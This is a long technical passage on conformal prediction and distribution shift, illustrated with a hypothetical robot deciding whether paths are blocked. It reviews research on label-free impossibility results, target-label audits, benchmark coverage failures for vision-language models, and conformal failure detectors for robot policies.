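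The theorem does not strictly apply to a digital camera, which can produce only finitely many images, but this helps little because the number of possible images is so large. Hore and Barber cite results showing that, for distributions over K possible values, even telling identical distributions from clearly different ones takes on the order of K^(2/3) samples. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with 256 levels per colour, K has more than 360,000 digits.

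Lower bounds are much easier to get, because the total variation distance is at least as large as the difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. If 10% of 1,000 calibration images are dim and 60% of 1,000 new ones are, the engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that the distance is at least 0.44. They can therefore use data to show that a radius is too small, but they cannot show that it is large enough without making assumptions.

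Hore and Barber propose a weaker distance for which an upper bound is possible. They add random noise of a chosen strength to every case in both samples and take the total variation distance between the blurred distributions. The upper bound is the blurred distance between the two samples plus a margin, which is 0.055 for 1,000 images each and 95% confidence. The strength is hard to choose. With too little noise, the samples remain separate points and the bound stays near 1 even for identical distributions, while too much noise makes all distributions look alike, so a small bound doesn't show that the original distributions are close. The range of useful strengths is wide in a few dimensions but becomes narrow once the dimension is well above the logarithm of the sample size, which is about 7 for 1,000 images.

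This again depends on the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. Hore and Barber prove this for data near a flat subspace and leave open the case of curved surfaces, which would probably describe images better. In their simulation with 20 dimensions and 200 samples from each distribution, the blurred distance separated different distributions from identical ones when the data varied mainly along one direction, but not when they varied along all 20.

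### Two deployments with the same data

Suppose the engineers could overcome all of this and knew the exact distribution of images in the new building. They would still lack the answers. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, work out what this costs when a component has to meet a coverage target separately for each true answer. They prove that two deployments can produce the same observable data but need different thresholds. For the robot, with a target of 90%, their construction looks like this:

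1. The engineers know the calibration distribution completely. They also know that 90% of deployment images show dry floors and 10% show floodwater.
2. A tenth of the dry paths are blocked, which makes 9% of all images. The score of the answer "blocked" on these images is at most q in 90% of cases.
3. The model is confident that flooded paths are clear, so on every floodwater image the score of "blocked" exceeds q by at least some margin γ.
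4. In one world the water is shallow and every flooded path is clear. All the blocked paths are dry, and q is the right threshold for "blocked".
5. In the other world the water is deep and every flooded path is blocked. Blocked paths now make up 19% of all images, and the threshold q covers only 43% of them. The right threshold is at least q + γ.
6. A rule without target labels receives the same data in both worlds, so it returns the same sets. To cover 90% of the blocked paths in the deep-water world, it must include "blocked" for at least 81% of floodwater images. In the shallow-water world, every one of these inclusions is unnecessary, and the robot stops at four puddles out of five that it could have crossed.

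Ninety percent of 19 is 17.1. The dry paths can supply at most 9 of these, so the remaining 8.1 have to come from the 10% of images that show floodwater. Because this last step uses only arithmetic, the result holds for any method of building prediction sets, including randomised ones, and more unlabelled images don't change it. Han and colleagues simulated such a pair of deployments and ran label-free rules on both 180 times. The outputs for the two deployments were identical each time.

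The earlier impossibility result came from Zhao's argument about two worlds with opposite answers, which relied on new inputs. The construction of Han and colleagues also works for images that were common in calibration, because it allows the labeling rule to change, as it did when the building manager decided that strip curtains count as clear. It also implies that a method that uses no labels can be valid in both worlds only if it produces larger sets than one of the worlds requires.

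As with the score distances discussed earlier, no calculation on the label-free data can return the right radius for both worlds.

### Older results on learning without target labels

Researchers in domain adaptation, which studies how to train a model on one distribution for use on another, met this problem earlier. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner with labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled examples from the target. They examine covariate shift and two other assumptions that people commonly make:

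- Similar inputs: the two input distributions are close, by a distance that only counts differences the available classifiers can detect.
- A good common classifier: at least one available classifier has a low error in both places.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a good common classifier are together sufficient for learning. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the covariate shift assumption cannot replace either condition. If one is missing, there are cases in which any learner has at least a 50% chance of an error of at least 50%.

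Their simplest example puts the inputs on a line. The source contains only odd multiples of a small number, all labeled 0, and the target only even multiples. The points interleave so finely that a threshold classifier can barely tell the two input distributions apart. The covariate shift assumption holds automatically because no point occurs in both the source and the target. Yet the target labels may be all 0 or all 1, and a learner's error rates in these two cases always add up to 100%.

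The paper also shows that reweighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, can increase error. It describes two tasks with identical labelled source data and identical unlabelled target data. Reweighting the source data lowers the target error from 100% to nearly zero in the first task, but raises it from nearly zero to 100% in the second, where the target labels are the opposite. Covariate shift holds only in the first task, and the learner can't tell from the data which task it has.

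Ordinary data cannot settle whether covariate shift holds either. When there are far more possible inputs than samples, as with images, the same input almost never appears in both the training data and the deployment data. Ben-David and colleagues point out that any labels are then consistent with the assumption. The robot's engineers could compare similar images instead of identical ones, but they would need labels from the new building and a reason to think similar images have the same label.

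Unlabelled data are still useful when stronger assumptions hold. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even then, the total number of examples required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings where most of these examples can be unlabelled target data and the labelled source sample can stay at its usual size.

### Assumptions that settle the threshold

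The theorem of Han and colleagues applies when inputs and answers may change together in any way. Engineers who can rule out some changes may not need target labels:

- Under a covariate shift with known, finite frequency ratios, they can reweight the calibration examples within each class.
- Under a label shift, separate thresholds for each answer remain valid without any correction.
- If no image-answer pair becomes more than B times as frequent as in calibration, the error rate can grow at most B-fold. For the building with 60% dim images B is 6, which gives a limit of 30%, while the true error is 20%.

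Knowing what causes a change can justify these assumptions. Switching off a lamp doesn't move furniture, so covariate shift is a reasonable assumption for a change in lighting. An engineer can make this argument only for changes someone has thought of, and every B is too small for floodwater. Pretraining can also supply knowledge about water, but the unlabelled images can't show whether the model uses it correctly in this building.

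Han and colleagues tested how well source calibration works under real shifts, with a coverage target of 90%. Their image classifiers use CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. They calibrated one on sketches of 345 kinds of object and tested it on photographs. With one threshold for all classes, average coverage was 97%, but coverage for the worst class was 46%. Separate thresholds for each class raised the worst class's coverage to 62%. But they lowered average coverage over the weakest tenth of classes from 87% to 78% and nearly tripled the size of the prediction sets, from 4.9 to 13.9 labels.

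On another image collection, where the shift was from clip art to photographs, separate thresholds raised coverage of the worst class from 19% to 86%. In an action-recognition test where the sensor changed, average coverage was about 50% and the worst class had almost none, whichever thresholds the researchers used. According to the paper, it is impossible to predict from the source thresholds alone which of these outcomes will occur. These few datasets show that a pretrained model can have an excellent average and still miss most examples of some class, but they don't show how often a deployed component would fail this way.

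### The target-label audit

If the engineers can obtain target labels, they can set the thresholds directly. The audit that Han and colleagues propose assumes no relation at all between calibration and deployment. For the robot, with 90% coverage for each answer and 95% confidence that both thresholds are valid, it works as follows:

1. Collect images from the new building at random and have a person label them, until there are m images for each true answer.
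2. Divide the allowed failure probability of 5% by twice the number of answers. With two answers, this gives 1.25% for each threshold.
3. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the m images and sort the scores.
4. Choose the lowest position in the sorted list at which the score falls short of 90% coverage with a probability of at most 1.25%. The binomial distribution gives this probability.
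5. If no position qualifies, set the threshold to infinity, so that every prediction set contains that answer.

The largest of m scores falls short only if all m images come from the easier 90% of the class, which happens with probability 0.9^m. At m = 42 this is 1.2%, so 42 labels per answer are the minimum for a finite threshold. The general formula is ln(δ/(2K)) / ln(1 − α), rounded up, where K is the number of classes, 1 − α the coverage and 1 − δ the confidence. At 95% confidence it gives these minimum numbers of labels per class:

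| Classes | 90% coverage | 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 437 |
| 10 | 57 | 597 |
| 345 | 91 | 949 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 1,055 |

The number of labels needed per class grows only logarithmically with the number of classes. The total still grows quickly, from 570 labels for 10 classes to 101,000 for 1,000 classes at 90% coverage.

With the minimum number of labels, the threshold is the highest score in the audit, and the prediction sets can be large. In a test with 60 classes of human actions, the minimum was 74 labels per class. With 79 labels per class, the audit's sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary conformal prediction on the same labels, and with 149 they were 2.25 times as large. Ordinary conformal prediction needs only 9 labels per class for a finite threshold at 90% coverage, but its guarantee holds on average over possible audits and doesn't ensure that all classes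 are valid at once.

Halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no method with a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this rate, or on how the total number of labels grows with the number of classes, by more than a constant factor.

Rare answers increase the number of labels needed. If one path in ten is blocked, the engineers must label about 420 random images on average to find 42 blocked ones. In a simulation with 345 classes, where the most common were ten times as frequent as the rarest, the researchers drew as many labels as they would have needed if the labels were split evenly among the classes, but on average 59% of the thresholds were still infinite.

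An audit is practical for a detector with ten fixed classes, taking perhaps a few days per building. A foundation-model component that accepts free-form instructions has no fixed list of classes, so each new task would need its own audit. An audit also makes the radius unnecessary in the audited building, because the engineers then have thresholds from that building's own data. A radius would be more useful for the next building, where they have no labels yet.

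### Learning a radius from past environments

A company whose robots have worked in many buildings could try to learn from those buildings how far a new one is likely to differ. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* does this by applying conformal prediction to whole environments instead of single images. For each past environment, the method measures the distance between the true distribution and the one engineers would have predicted. A model estimates this distance from features of the environment, such as a building's size or age. The method then adds a margin to the estimate, taken from the sorted list of the model's past underestimates. For 95% confidence, the margin is the largest past underestimate if there are 19 past buildings, and infinite if there are fewer.

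The theorem assumes that the past environments and the new one are exchangeable. This may be reasonable if the company draws its buildings from one stable population, and the learned radius would then cover recurring differences such as lighting, floor coverings and the amount of clutter. The assumption fails if the company moves from offices into hospitals, or if the new building floods and none of the old ones did. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem allows one new building in twenty to lie outside the learned radius.

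The experimental results depend heavily on this assumption. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* reports that sets centred on a neural network's prediction, with a target of 95%, succeeded 94.7% of the time when the new tasks fell within the range of the old ones, 91.0% and 76.2% in two ranges that the network had not seen, and 19.4% when the prediction model was deliberately wrong. The success rate of about 70% mentioned earlier is the average over these four conditions. Sets centred on the past data reached about 95% in the first three conditions and 69% in the last. In a separate simulation of 1,500 time steps with an abrupt change, a margin fixed in advance covered 59% of the steps. Methods that adjusted the radius as outcomes came in covered about 95%, but needed between 123 and 292 observations after the change to recover.

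We also need a way to obtain the past distances. The researchers knew the true distributions in the simulations but not for real financial returns, where the paper does not claim coverage. The robot company would face the difficulties described above if it measured distances between images. Distances between scores are more practical, but they require an audit with labels in every past building.

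Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also learn the shape of the ambiguity set. They start from a model that forecasts a single bounded number, such as the length of a power outage, and use held-out outcomes to find where the forecasts put too much or too little probability. Correcting these errors moves the centre of the set and changes the distance measure that defines it. They prove that a radius that shrinks to zero as the data grow is large enough. If engineers instead refit a model of the wrong form, the radius can't fall below the distance between the best model of that form and the truth, however much data they have.

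This is an improvement for forecasts with a persistent error, but the radius that shrinks is again an allowance for sampling error. The theorem assumes that the held-out outcomes are independent draws from the population in which the decision will be made. Zhou and colleagues, studying outages in Indianapolis, set the radius each month from the previous 12 months. Their method had lower and more stable losses than the standard ones over most of the period, including for severe outages, so the past year was evidently a useful guide there. Outages in one city, like the energy traders' market, produce outcomes steadily, which first-time hazards do not.

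### Conditions outside the audit

An audit's guarantee applies to new images from the distribution that the engineers sampled, and only as an average over each class. If steel cables make up 5% of the blocked paths and the model misses every one, coverage for "blocked" can still be 95%, above a target of 90%. The audit may also contain no examples of a rare condition. If a condition accounts for 1% of blocked paths, there is a 66% chance that it won't appear in 42 labelled images of blocked paths.

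The engineers can reduce both problems by auditing important conditions separately, with at least 42 labels for each. However, they first have to name the conditions and find or stage enough examples, which is practical for cables and dim light but not for a hazard nobody has thought of.

Changes over time are harder to deal with. Labels describe the building as it was when the robot took the images, and the guarantee extends to later images only if the distribution stays the same. Regular audits shorten the period in which a change can go unnoticed, and a monthly audit may be enough for slow changes, such as the seasons or a gradual rearrangement of furniture. But if a pipe bursts the day after an audit, the robot will enter the water with thresholds set when the building was dry, and it will have acted on images of the flood before any of them are labelled.

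## Benchmark tests on shifted images and questions

Benchmark tests show how a threshold performs after the inputs change but before the first new labels arrive. Researchers set the threshold on ordinary images, apply it unchanged to altered ones, and count the mistakes using labels that the method never received. The robot's engineers can't do this for a flood that hasn't happened, but they can learn from other people's tests how fast coverage falls and which classes it falls in first.

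### A fixed budget on corrupted images

Long and colleagues tested their thresholds on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Their classifier was ResNet-152, a conventional image network, not a foundation model, so the results are better evidence about the thresholds than about the robot's component. In each of 200 trials they drew 1,000 clean images, set a threshold for 90% coverage and applied it to corrupted versions of the other 49,000.

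With plain conformal prediction, coverage under Gaussian noise fell from 87% at the mildest level to 50% at the most severe. Coverage on clean images is 90%, so the total variation distance between the scores on clean images and those on the noisiest images must be at least 0.40. A 90% guarantee requires ρ to be below 0.10, so no value of ρ alone could have covered this shift.

The robust methods need values for ε and ρ, which the paper calls the shift budget. Long and colleagues set ε to 0.002 and ρ to 2%, chosen so that the average guarantee of Aolaritei and colleagues would reach 90% at severity 1. With this budget, the stronger guarantee, which has to hold for the calibration set actually drawn, survived at severities 1 and 2 for noise, motion blur and fog. It failed as the corruption grew. The mildest motion blur shows what each method costs:

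| Method | Average coverage | Calibration sets that reached 90% | Median set size | Trials that returned all 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conformal prediction | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Robust, average guarantee | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Robust, stronger guarantee | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Robust, with an added Wasserstein margin | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

The method in the last row allows for sampling error by adding a fixed margin of 0.02 to the threshold instead of moving to a higher calibration score. If the threshold is already 0.98, this margin and ε together push it past 1, the highest possible score. The guarantee was therefore vacuous in about a third of the trials, even though the blur barely reduced the plain method's coverage. Long and colleagues also varied the two parts of the budget separately. The prediction sets grew much faster with ε than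 with ρ, so when scores have a maximum, raising ρ adds robustness with a smaller increase in set size.

Fitting the budget at severity 1 and then using it at severities 2 to 5 is a small test of whether a radius carries over to an unmeasured shift. Here it carried over to severity 2 but no further. The higher severities were stronger versions of the same corruptions, which is about the mildest unexpected shift a deployed model could face.

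### Multiple-choice questions and driving

The same study includes one foundation model, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 71.7% of 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. Plain conformal prediction averaged 90.1% coverage with 1.8 options per set, but only 56% of the calibration sets gave at least 90% coverage. The strictest correction for sampling error raised that share to 100%, with about 2.0 options per set. With a fixed margin of just 0.003, the method returned all four options in 16% of trials.

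These numbers reflect only sampling error, because Long and colleagues drew the calibration and test questions at random from the same pool. They did not calibrate on some subjects and test on others, which would have produced a shift, so the experiment does not show how a language model's coverage responds when users change the kind of question they ask.

The driving experiment includes shifts, but it uses a simple rule instead of a learned model. The rule predicts where a vehicle will be six seconds later by assuming that it keeps its speed and heading. The vehicles come from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. The score is the distance in metres between the predicted and true positions, and the prediction set is a circle around the predicted position.

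Moving from Boston to Singapore hardly changed the scores. The 90th-percentile error was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. Calibrating on vehicles that drove straight and testing on vehicles that turned had a much larger effect, raising this error from 20.2 to 29.7 metres and reducing plain coverage to 67%. A distance between images would presumably have rated the change of city as the larger shift, since the streets of the two cities look different and a turning car looks much like any other. A robot company that picks its radius by how different the new place looks could make the same mistake.

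With ε set to 5 metres and ρ to 5%, the stronger guarantee held for turning vehicles, and the circle's radius grew from 20 to 37 metres. Because a distance has no maximum, the threshold never became vacuous, as it did for images. But the larger circle leaves a planner little road to use, since the planner must keep out of an area more than 70 metres across.

### Good averages and failing classes

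*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) tests three vision-language models: CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. Each model compares an image with a list of class names and picks the best match. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

Most of the results use an adaptive score. The ordinary score of a class is one minus its probability. The adaptive score adds up the probabilities from the top of the model's ranking down to that class. If the model gives "dog" 60%, "wolf" 25% and "fox" 10%, then "fox" has an ordinary score of 0.90 and an adaptive score of 0.95. When an unfamiliar image leads the model to spread its probability over many classes, more of them enter the prediction set before the sum passes the threshold, so the set grows with the model's uncertainty.

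Sharma and Dutta calibrated each model on half of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with a target coverage of 90%, and tested it on ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 drawings for each of the same 1,000 classes. Average coverage was about 86% for all three models, but more than 40% of the classes were below the target, between 10% and 12% were below 70%, and the worst classes had zero coverage.

With only 50 drawings per class, some classes will look bad by chance. Even if every class had a true coverage of 90%, the worst of the 1,000 would typically show about 74%. To separate chance from failure, Sharma and Dutta simulated such an ideal predictor 10,000 times and recorded the lowest class coverage in each run. They set a floor at the value that only 2.5% of the runs fell below, which was 70%, or 35 of the 50 drawings. An ideal predictor would rarely have even one class below this floor,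 but the real predictors had 100 or more. Their lower average coverage doesn't explain this, because only about one class in 1,000 would fall below the floor if every class had a true coverage of 86%.

Nor does a stricter target solve the problem. For CLIP on the sketches, raising it had this effect:

| Target | Average coverage | Coverage of the worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
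| 90% | 86.2% | 0% | 27 |
| 99% | 98.4% | 2% | 140 |
| 99.5% | 99.2% | 8% | 210 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 31% | 453 |

At the strictest target, the sets contain nearly half of all classes but still omit the right answer more than two-thirds of the time for the worst class.

Larger models did not fix this. Across three sizes of each model, accuracy on the sketches rose by 7 to 13 percentage points, but the share of classes below the floor stayed between 10% and 13%. Even the largest of these models is small compared with the multimodal systems of 2026, so the trend is only suggestive. The choice of pretraining data also made little difference. In each of six same-size models pretrained on different data, 10% to 15% of classes failed, and the model with the smallest prediction sets had the most failing classes.

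Some classes have low coverage even without a shift. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, coverage of the worst class was about 20%. On a collection of 196 car models, CLIP had an average coverage of 90% but a worst-class coverage of 18%, even though the calibration and test images came from the same source. On food photographs, all three models were close to the target in nearly every class until Sharma and Dutta blurred the images. Coverage then fell below the floor in 52% of the classes for OpenCLIP and 18% for SigLIP, but only 1% for CLIP. It seems that failures don't show up in an average wherever some classes are much harder than others, and that a shift can make easy classes hard.

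They also ran a smaller version of the corruption test. At the strongest Gaussian noise, SigLIP's coverage with the adaptive score fell to 53%, close to what Long and colleagues measured for ResNet-152 with the ordinary score. CLIP did better on average, but all three models produced sets of 146 to 271 classes at this noise level. Pretraining on web data evidently did not generally protect the models against image noise.

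### Why the clean images gave no warning

Sharma and Dutta found that a class's results on clean photographs were a poor guide to its coverage on sketches, so engineers could not rely on them to find the failing classes before deployment. They compared each class's coverage on the sketches with four measurements on clean photographs: its coverage, its accuracy, the model's confidence and the probability given to the true class. The rank correlations were all between 0.06 and 0.19, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and about 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation with accuracy on the sketches themselves was about 0.7, but computing it requires labelled sketches.

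The thresholds changed as unpredictably as the coverage. The correlation between the threshold a class needed on clean photographs and the one it needed on sketches was at most 0.20, and about 55% of the classes needed a higher one on sketches. Separate thresholds for each class therefore left the worst class's coverage at zero on the sketches, although they had raised it from about 20% to more than 50% on clean images.

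The average stays high because of the images CLIP classifies correctly. Its first choice was correct for 48% of the sketches, and the prediction set contained the true class for nearly all of these. When the first choice was wrong, the set still contained the true class about three-quarters of the time. In the failing classes, most first choices were wrong, and the true class typically ranked between fifth and ninth, too low for a slightly higher threshold to include it.

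Engineers can't identify these classes from unlabelled sketches either. Suppose the model takes most drawings of one dog breed for another. The engineers can see that it predicts the second breed unusually often, but they can't tell which of those drawings show the first. Coverage depends on the true class, and without labels they can see only the predicted class. Han and colleagues proved that unlabelled data can't determine the threshold in the worst case. Sharma and Dutta report that several natural warning signs also fail on an ordinary benchmark. They note that a more elaborate predictor built from the clean data might do better, so this is not an impossibility result.

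For the robot, "blocked" could be one of the classes that fail. Its engineers might measure good coverage for blocked paths in the calibration buildings and good average coverage in the new building, but they couldn't tell from these results whether the robot can still recognise an obstacle in the new building.

### Labels supplied as text

To test how the list of class names affects coverage, Sharma and Dutta calibrated the models on 250 classes and then added 750 other names. The images still came from the original 250 classes. With the ordinary score, coverage fell from 90% to 78–80% because some of the probability assigned to the true class shifted to the added names. With the adaptive score, it fell by less than four percentage points because most of the added names ranked below the true class.

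Only the text changed in this test; the camera and the scenes stayed the same. A robot could lose coverage in the same way if its operator extended the list of obstacles from "box" and "chair" to a hundred items, even though a radius measured on images would stay at zero.

The scaling of a model's scores also affects the size of the sets. SigLIP scores each class name separately, so its raw scores don't add up to 1 across the classes. When Sharma and Dutta used these raw scores in the adaptive method, the sets for the sketches had 99% coverage but contained 940 of the 1,000 classes on average, which made them almost useless. Rescaling the scores to add up to 1 reduced the sets to about nine classes, and the other SigLIP results here use the rescaled scores.

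### Conf-OT and other repairs

The most ambitious repair that Sharma and Dutta tried is Conf-OT, a method that Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, designed for a different gap. CLIP learned from web data that differ from the images of any particular task, and this mismatch makes its prediction sets larger than necessary. Retraining the model on the calibration images would reduce the mismatch, but Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues note that it also breaks exchangeability, since the model would then treat those images differently from new ones. Conf-OT adjusts both together:

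1. Collect the calibration images and a batch of unlabelled test images, and put the model's score for every class and image into one table.
2. Count how often each class occurs among the calibration labels.
3. Rescale the rows and columns of the table in turn, until every image has the same total weight and every class has a total that matches its frequency in calibration. This is a standard way of solving an optimal transport problem, the same kind of problem that defines the Wasserstein distance.
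4. Run ordinary conformal prediction on the adjusted scores.

The method uses only the model's outputs and requires no training. In tests on 15 datasets, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues obtained prediction sets up to 20% smaller while keeping the guaranteed coverage. The guarantee assumes that calibration and test images come from the same distribution, so the test on sketches goes beyond what they designed the method for.

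Sharma and Dutta found that Conf-OT still raised average coverage on the sketches from 86% to between 89% and 90%, with prediction sets of about the same size, and nearly halved CLIP's average shortfall per class. But coverage of the worst class remained at zero for all three models. They varied the settings and never got it above 2% for CLIP, and running the original code on CLIP's scores also gave zero.

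One possible reason is that step 3 gives each class the right total weight but can't ensure that the weight comes from the right images. The method also assumes that classes are as frequent in deployment as in calibration. On the building site, where half the paths are blocked, it would push the robot's answers towards the offices' rate of one in ten. Finally, it needs a batch of images from the new conditions, which the robot doesn't have when it reaches the first flooded corridor.

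Other repairs that use no labels did no better for the worst classes. Pooling similar classes to get more calibration data for each threshold left the worst class at zero coverage. Treating the model's first choices as correct labels sharply lowered average coverage, to between 61% and 71%, because those labels are wrong for exactly the classes that need a new threshold.

Labelled sketches raised coverage of the worst class to between 50% and 55% with 15 per class, or 15,000 in total, and to about 75% with all the labels available for calibration. Sharma and Dutta describe 75% as still below the target, but it is above their own floor of 70%, so chance may account for much of the remaining gap. With five or fewer labels per class, every prediction set contained all 1,000 classes.

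Two less demanding measures protect average coverage. One is to calibrate on harder images than those expected in use. Thresholds set on the sketches gave 93% coverage on ordinary photographs and 91% to 92% on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test images. This is a practical substitute for a radius, since engineers can stage the worst conditions they can think of and calibrate on those. It works only if later conditions are milder than the staged ones. Sharma and Dutta also warn that their ordering of three datasets is not a general scale of difficulty.

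The other measure is to act only on images whose prediction set contains at most five classes. This kept from 47% of the sketches for CLIP to 74% for SigLIP, and coverage on those was 88% to 90%. That coverage was observed but is not guaranteed, because selecting images by the model's output changes the population. The measure also skips many of the hardest images instead of classifying them correctly.

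### A more favourable reading

Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) reached a more positive conclusion from similar tests in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* They left 17 vision and vision-language models unchanged and trained a single extra layer on top of each to assign classes. On ordinary ImageNet images, CLIP's sets contained 9.5 classes on average with the adaptive score, compared with 38.8 for a network of the same architecture trained only on ImageNet, though the two were about equally accurate. Pretraining on broad data thus gave smaller sets for the same coverage, and these are more useful to any component that has to act on them.

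They then calibrated three of the models on ImageNet and tested them on four shifted collections. Besides ImageNet-V2 and the sketches, these were ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of the objects, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs selected because they fool classifiers. The ranges below cover the three models in each study, with the adaptive score and a target of 90%:

| Test images | Average coverage, Sharma and Dutta | Average coverage, Fillioux and colleagues | Worst class, Fillioux and colleagues |
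|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 87–89% | 86–89% | 3–19% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 86% | 88–90% | 22–32% |
| ImageNet-R | 88–91% | 90–93% | 43–60% |
| ImageNet-A | 65–82% | 88–91% | 0% |

In both studies, the adaptive score protected average coverage better than the ordinary score did, by returning larger sets. On ImageNet-A, Fillioux and colleagues measured coverage of only 53% to 65% with the ordinary score, while the sets from the adaptive score grew to between 25 and 60 classes. Both studies also found that average coverage can be good even when one class has no coverage, as the last row shows. The zero on ImageNet-A is weaker evidence than the zero on the sketches, because some ImageNet-A classes have few images and a minimum over many small classes is noisy.

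The two papers disagree about how well average coverage holds up under shift. Fillioux and colleagues write that the adaptive method doesn't violate the coverage guarantee in challenging scenarios, which is nearly true of their own averages. Sharma and Dutta found this clearly false for the zero-shot models on ImageNet-A. The difference may come from the extra layer, which Fillioux and colleagues trained on labelled images, whereas the zero-shot models had only class names. Fillioux and colleagues also don't make clear whether they trained the layer on ImageNet or on the variant they then tested. If they used the variant, the model had already learned from the new conditions.

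In another of their experiments, labels helped less when the test images differed from the labelled ones. Adapting CLIP with 16 labelled images per class cut the adaptive sets from about 7 classes to about 3 when the new images were like the labelled ones. When CLIP was adapted on ImageNet and tested on shifted collections, the sets went from 19 classes to between 16 and 19.

Which of the two readings to use depends on what the component is for. Software that sorts a photo archive can tolerate nearly always missing a few classes, so the advice to use a pretrained model with an adaptive score is sound there. That advice is not enough for the robot, which must not miss "blocked".

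### What the benchmarks leave out

The researchers knew every shift in these tests beforehand and had the correct answers. Long and colleagues could therefore choose ε and ρ by checking which values reached 90% on corrupted images. The robot's engineers have no labelled images of the flood, so they can't choose the values this way. Long and colleagues list estimating the budget from data and allowing for the error in that estimate as an open problem.

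The benchmarks also always include the correct answer among the available labels. For example, a sketch of a violin in ImageNet-Sketch has the correct label "violin", which is one of the 1,000 labels. In deployment, the camera may show something that none of the labels describes, and then even a set containing every label is wrong. Coverage on ImageNet-Sketch does not measure performance in such cases.

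Similar images in the pretraining data may also inflate these results. Sketches, paintings and blurred photographs are common on the web, so the drawings, though unlike the calibration photographs, may still resemble some of the hundreds of millions or billions of web images these models learned from.

To measure this overlap, researchers would have to search the pretraining data for close matches to each test image and, ideally, train a second model without them. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues describe CLIP's pretraining data as inaccessible, so outsiders can't do that search. The closest available evidence is Sharma and Dutta's comparison of six training collections, which produced similar averages and similar failures. But all six are large and probably contain many drawings, so the comparison can't show how a model trained without drawings would perform.

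The overlap weakens the finding that average coverage on sketches is near 90%, because sketches in the pretraining data may have helped. It makes the failures on some classes more worrying. If the models had already learned from many drawings and still missed nearly every example of those classes, there is little reason to expect better from them on images that are new in both senses. Engineers can reduce the overlap by collecting test images in a private building after the model's release, which for a robot means running it there.

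## Robot trials outside the calibration conditions

In robot trials, researchers count completed and failed runs rather than right and wrong labels, and one bad grasp changes every image that follows. Most recent trials outside the calibration conditions use vision-language-action policies, which output motion commands rather than answers like "clear" that a conformal threshold could check. Researchers therefore leave the policy unchanged and add a failure detector, which raises an alarm when the current run seems likely to fail.

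### How a failure detector works

Before the policy's network outputs an action, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, found that in some policies the hidden states of failing runs fall in the same region even when the tasks differ. Their detector, also called SAFE, works like this:

1. Run the policy on many tasks, record the hidden states at every time step, and mark each run as a success or a failure at the end.
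2. Train a probe, a network of one or two layers, to turn the hidden states into a risk score that is high in failed runs and low in successful ones.
3. Set aside some successful runs of the same tasks and compute their risk scores. For each time step, find the average score and the usual spread around it.
4. For each of these runs, record the largest amount by which its score exceeds the average, in units of the spread. Use these amounts as conformal scores and compute their threshold q for an allowed error α.
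5. Set the alarm threshold for each time step to the average plus q times the spread. In use, the detector raises an alarm the first time the score exceeds the threshold.

This is conformal prediction with one score per run. Because step 4 takes the worst moment of each run, the guarantee covers whole runs. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the ones set aside, the probability that it ever triggers an alarm is at most α.

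The guarantee limits only false alarms. Steps 3 to 5 use no failed runs, so nothing limits the share of failures the detector misses. A probe that always output zero would satisfy the guarantee, since it would never raise an alarm. For a robot that works near people, a missed failure is usually worse than a false alarm.

### New tasks

According to Gu and colleagues, these policies succeed in 80–90% of runs on tasks from their training but only 30–60% on new tasks. A detector is therefore most useful on new tasks, for which engineers have no calibration runs. Detectors that compare inputs with the training data would tend to flag every new task, including those the policy can do, so SAFE learns from whether runs succeeded or failed instead.

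In the real-robot trial, Gu and colleagues collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tabletop tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. They trained and calibrated the detector on ten tasks and tested it on the other three, and repeated this with five different splits. Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 50% for random guessing.

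The better of the two SAFE probes reached 87% on familiar tasks but only 64% on new ones, where the best alternative method reached 60%. In simulation the drop was much smaller, from 81% to 78% on average. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more diverse, so their failures had less in common.

The limit on false alarms did not reliably hold on new tasks either. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the false-alarm rate stayed close to α in two simulated settings but exceeded it in two others and on the real robot. None of the alternative detectors stayed within the limit in all five settings.

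Many of the alarms came early. For one policy in simulation, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, when the arm had hardly moved. The probe may have learned which scenes or tasks the policy usually fails in, which would be less useful in a new kind of scene.

Simulated results can also make a detector look better than it is. In LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that most of these trials use, a run ends as soon as the task succeeds, while a failed run always lasts the full time. A detector could therefore separate successes from failures perfectly just by measuring elapsed time. Gu and colleagues avoided this by comparing the runs of each task only up to the length of the shortest one.

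### A detector that always raises the alarm

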